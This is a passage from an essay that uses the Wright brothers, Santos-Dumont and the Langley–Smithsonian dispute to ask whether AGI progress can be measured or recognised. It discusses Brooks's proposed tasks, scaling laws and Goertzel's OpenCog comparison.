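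Flight was missing more than that. The Wright brothers also needed lift figures that suited their wings, better propellers and an engine. Control looks like the single missing piece partly because we know the outcome. The hundred is not a literal count either. Brooks illustrates it with two jobs that he would like to see replace the Turing test. In one, a robot cares for an ageing man at home for years, learning who his visitors are, judging when to help him out of bed and understanding his speech as he starts to lose words. In the other, an AI planner designs a hospital's dialysis ward as if nobody had ever built one, and explains its choices to the client.

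These jobs require many abilities, but a single idea may supply several of them. Since 2018, training large models mainly on text has produced some of the abilities that Brooks's planner needs, such as reading a client's documents and discussing them in ordinary language. It has contributed much less to the carer's job, judging by how often robots still fail at housework. Brooks may be right that much is missing, but his list would be better evidence that AGI is far off if he could show that each item needs its own solution.

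### No lift equation for intelligence

The Wrights' measurements were useful because the lift equation let them calculate how far a wing fell short of the lift they needed and what would make up the difference. For example, a wing that produces a third of the lift it needs must have three times the area or fly about 73 per cent faster. In practice the area must more than triple, because a larger wing also weighs more.

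Nobody can calculate the remaining distance to AGI from a score of 57 out of 100 on the scale in *A Definition of AGI*. The missing 43 points might require one new kind of memory or several discoveries that no one has made. METR's chart shows how quickly time horizons have grown, but it doesn't mark a task length at which general intelligence begins. Hayes and Ford hoped that computer science would give the study of thinking an equivalent of aerodynamic theory. Computer science has explained a great deal about what machines can compute, but it has not produced an accepted equation for calculating the distance to AGI from a test score.

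AI's closest equivalent to the lift equation is a family of equations called scaling laws, which predict how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink as developers add computing power and data. Engineers use them somewhat as the Wrights used theirs, to estimate from small models how a large one will perform. A builder in 1902 knew that a machine with enough lift would stay up, but a developer who knows a model's error rate still needs a theory of intelligence to determine what the model will be able to do and whether that ability is general.

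This difference weakens Goertzel's comparison at its most important point. The Wrights and their rivals used the same lift equation, but Goertzel's team had no measurement that its critics also accepted. People who doubted that its navigation work was relevant to general intelligence did not share the team's theory.

### The theories we remember

The comparison with the wind tunnel is also flattering because the aeroplane flew. Langley had a theory and models that flew, and Maxim's machine lifted itself off its track, but neither man achieved controlled, piloted flight. Before 1903, both could have said that their tests were meaningful only to people who shared their understanding.

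Suppose ten teams each have their own theory and encouraging test results, and one team succeeds. Later writers will describe that team's results as the early signs and mostly forget the others. Goertzel's description fits all ten teams, so someone with only that description to go on should give each team a one-in-ten chance. Yudkowsky makes the same point about newspapers from before the first flight. Today's reader knows which events to notice and what they meant, while the people who wrote about them at the time did not know they were signs, or were very unsure.

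In 2012 Goertzel compared his OpenCog team to the Wright brothers. Fourteen years later, the most capable AI systems are language models, which came out of a different line of research. That does not prove that his team's tests were meaningless, because a later system might still vindicate its theory. But nobody could have told from the comparison whether OpenCog's approach would succeed, as the aeroplane did, or be overtaken, as the airship was.

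### Arguments that outlived the demonstration

Flight at least had a public demonstration. The Henry Ford's *The Wrights* says that Wilbur's flights near Le Mans in 1908 silenced the sceptics. One was Ernest Archdeacon, a prominent member of the French Aero Club. In January 1908 Chanute complained of the "outrageous" things Archdeacon had said at a club dinner, but Archdeacon publicly made amends after seeing Wilbur fly. That November Wilbur told Chanute that the French seemed to be making up for their former abuse.

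These flights settled in 1908 whether the Wrights could fly, but some people still dispute who flew first. On 12 November 1906 Santos-Dumont flew a biplane, the 14-bis, for 220 metres in Paris, in front of officials from the Aero Club. The Wrights had covered 24 miles in a single flight the year before, but few people had seen it. According to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*, they then stopped flying until 1908. A Parisian in 1906 had good reason to give more credit to a short flight that anybody could watch than to reports of long flights in Ohio.

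Many Brazilians still regard Santos-Dumont as the inventor of the aeroplane. They can argue this without disputing the Wrights' account, because the 14-bis took off on its own wheels, while the Wrights' 1903 machine ran along a rail into a strong wind. From 1904 the brothers usually added a falling weight to pull the aircraft forward. Dayton History Books describes how Wilbur still used this method at Le Mans, with a track about sixty feet long and a rope that dropped away as the machine rose. Santos-Dumont has a good claim to be first if an aeroplane has to get off the ground without outside help, but the Wrights were far ahead if it has to stay up and go where the pilot wants, since a falling weight cannot keep a machine in the air for 24 miles and the 14-bis flew in roughly a straight line.

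Both sides can agree on what each machine did but disagree about whether the launching gear is part of the aircraft, much as people disagree about whether a harness is part of an AI system.

The other dispute was about what an old test had shown. In 1914 the Smithsonian Institution, which Langley had run until his death in 1906, let Glenn Curtiss rebuild and retest Langley's failed full-size machine. Curtiss was an aircraft builder who was fighting the Wrights' patent in court. The rebuilt machine made some short flights from a lake in New York State. The Smithsonian took this as proof that Langley's design had been sound, and according to the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness*, it called Langley's machine the "first man-carrying flying machine capable of sustained flight".

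But Curtiss had altered the wings and their bracing, among many other changes, and the Smithsonian had not said so. The altered machine's flight was poor evidence about the 1903 original, because Curtiss had eleven more years of knowledge to draw on and might have fixed the original's faults. Orville protested for years, and in 1928 he lent the brothers' 1903 aeroplane to a museum in London. In 1942 the Smithsonian published a list of the changes and withdrew its claim. The FAA records that the Wrights' aeroplane returned to the United States twenty years after it left, shortly after Orville's death.

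By 1914 engineers on both sides accepted the same theory of flight, so a difference in theory cannot explain the 28-year quarrel. The Smithsonian was defending its former head, Curtiss wanted to win a lawsuit, and the public did not know what had been tested. A shared theory of intelligence would not prevent such disputes either. Laboratories announcing results would still have to say what help the system had and what they had changed.

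However, the main question about flight had become easy. People who watched Wilbur circle the field could agree that he was flying without deciding whether the launching rail counted. There may be no such demonstration of general intelligence, because no machine can show in an afternoon that it can do nearly everything a person can. Brockman and Huang have said that AGI is here, or probably here, and many people who have used the same model disagree. Astra may be a borderline case, like the 14-bis, and a better machine will make the question easy. Or Goertzel may have been too optimistic when he wrote that recognising human-level AGI is not so hard.

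His comparison supports a narrower conclusion than he needed. The wind tunnel figures were good even though the best-known doubters ignored them, so a test can have value even when sceptics are indifferent to it. But a designer's confidence doesn't show that a test is sound, since Langley was sure that his models had proved the principle, and his full-size machine fell into the river. If every designer on the right track trusts their own tests, and nine in ten on the wrong track do too, then a designer's trust favours their being on the right track by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.
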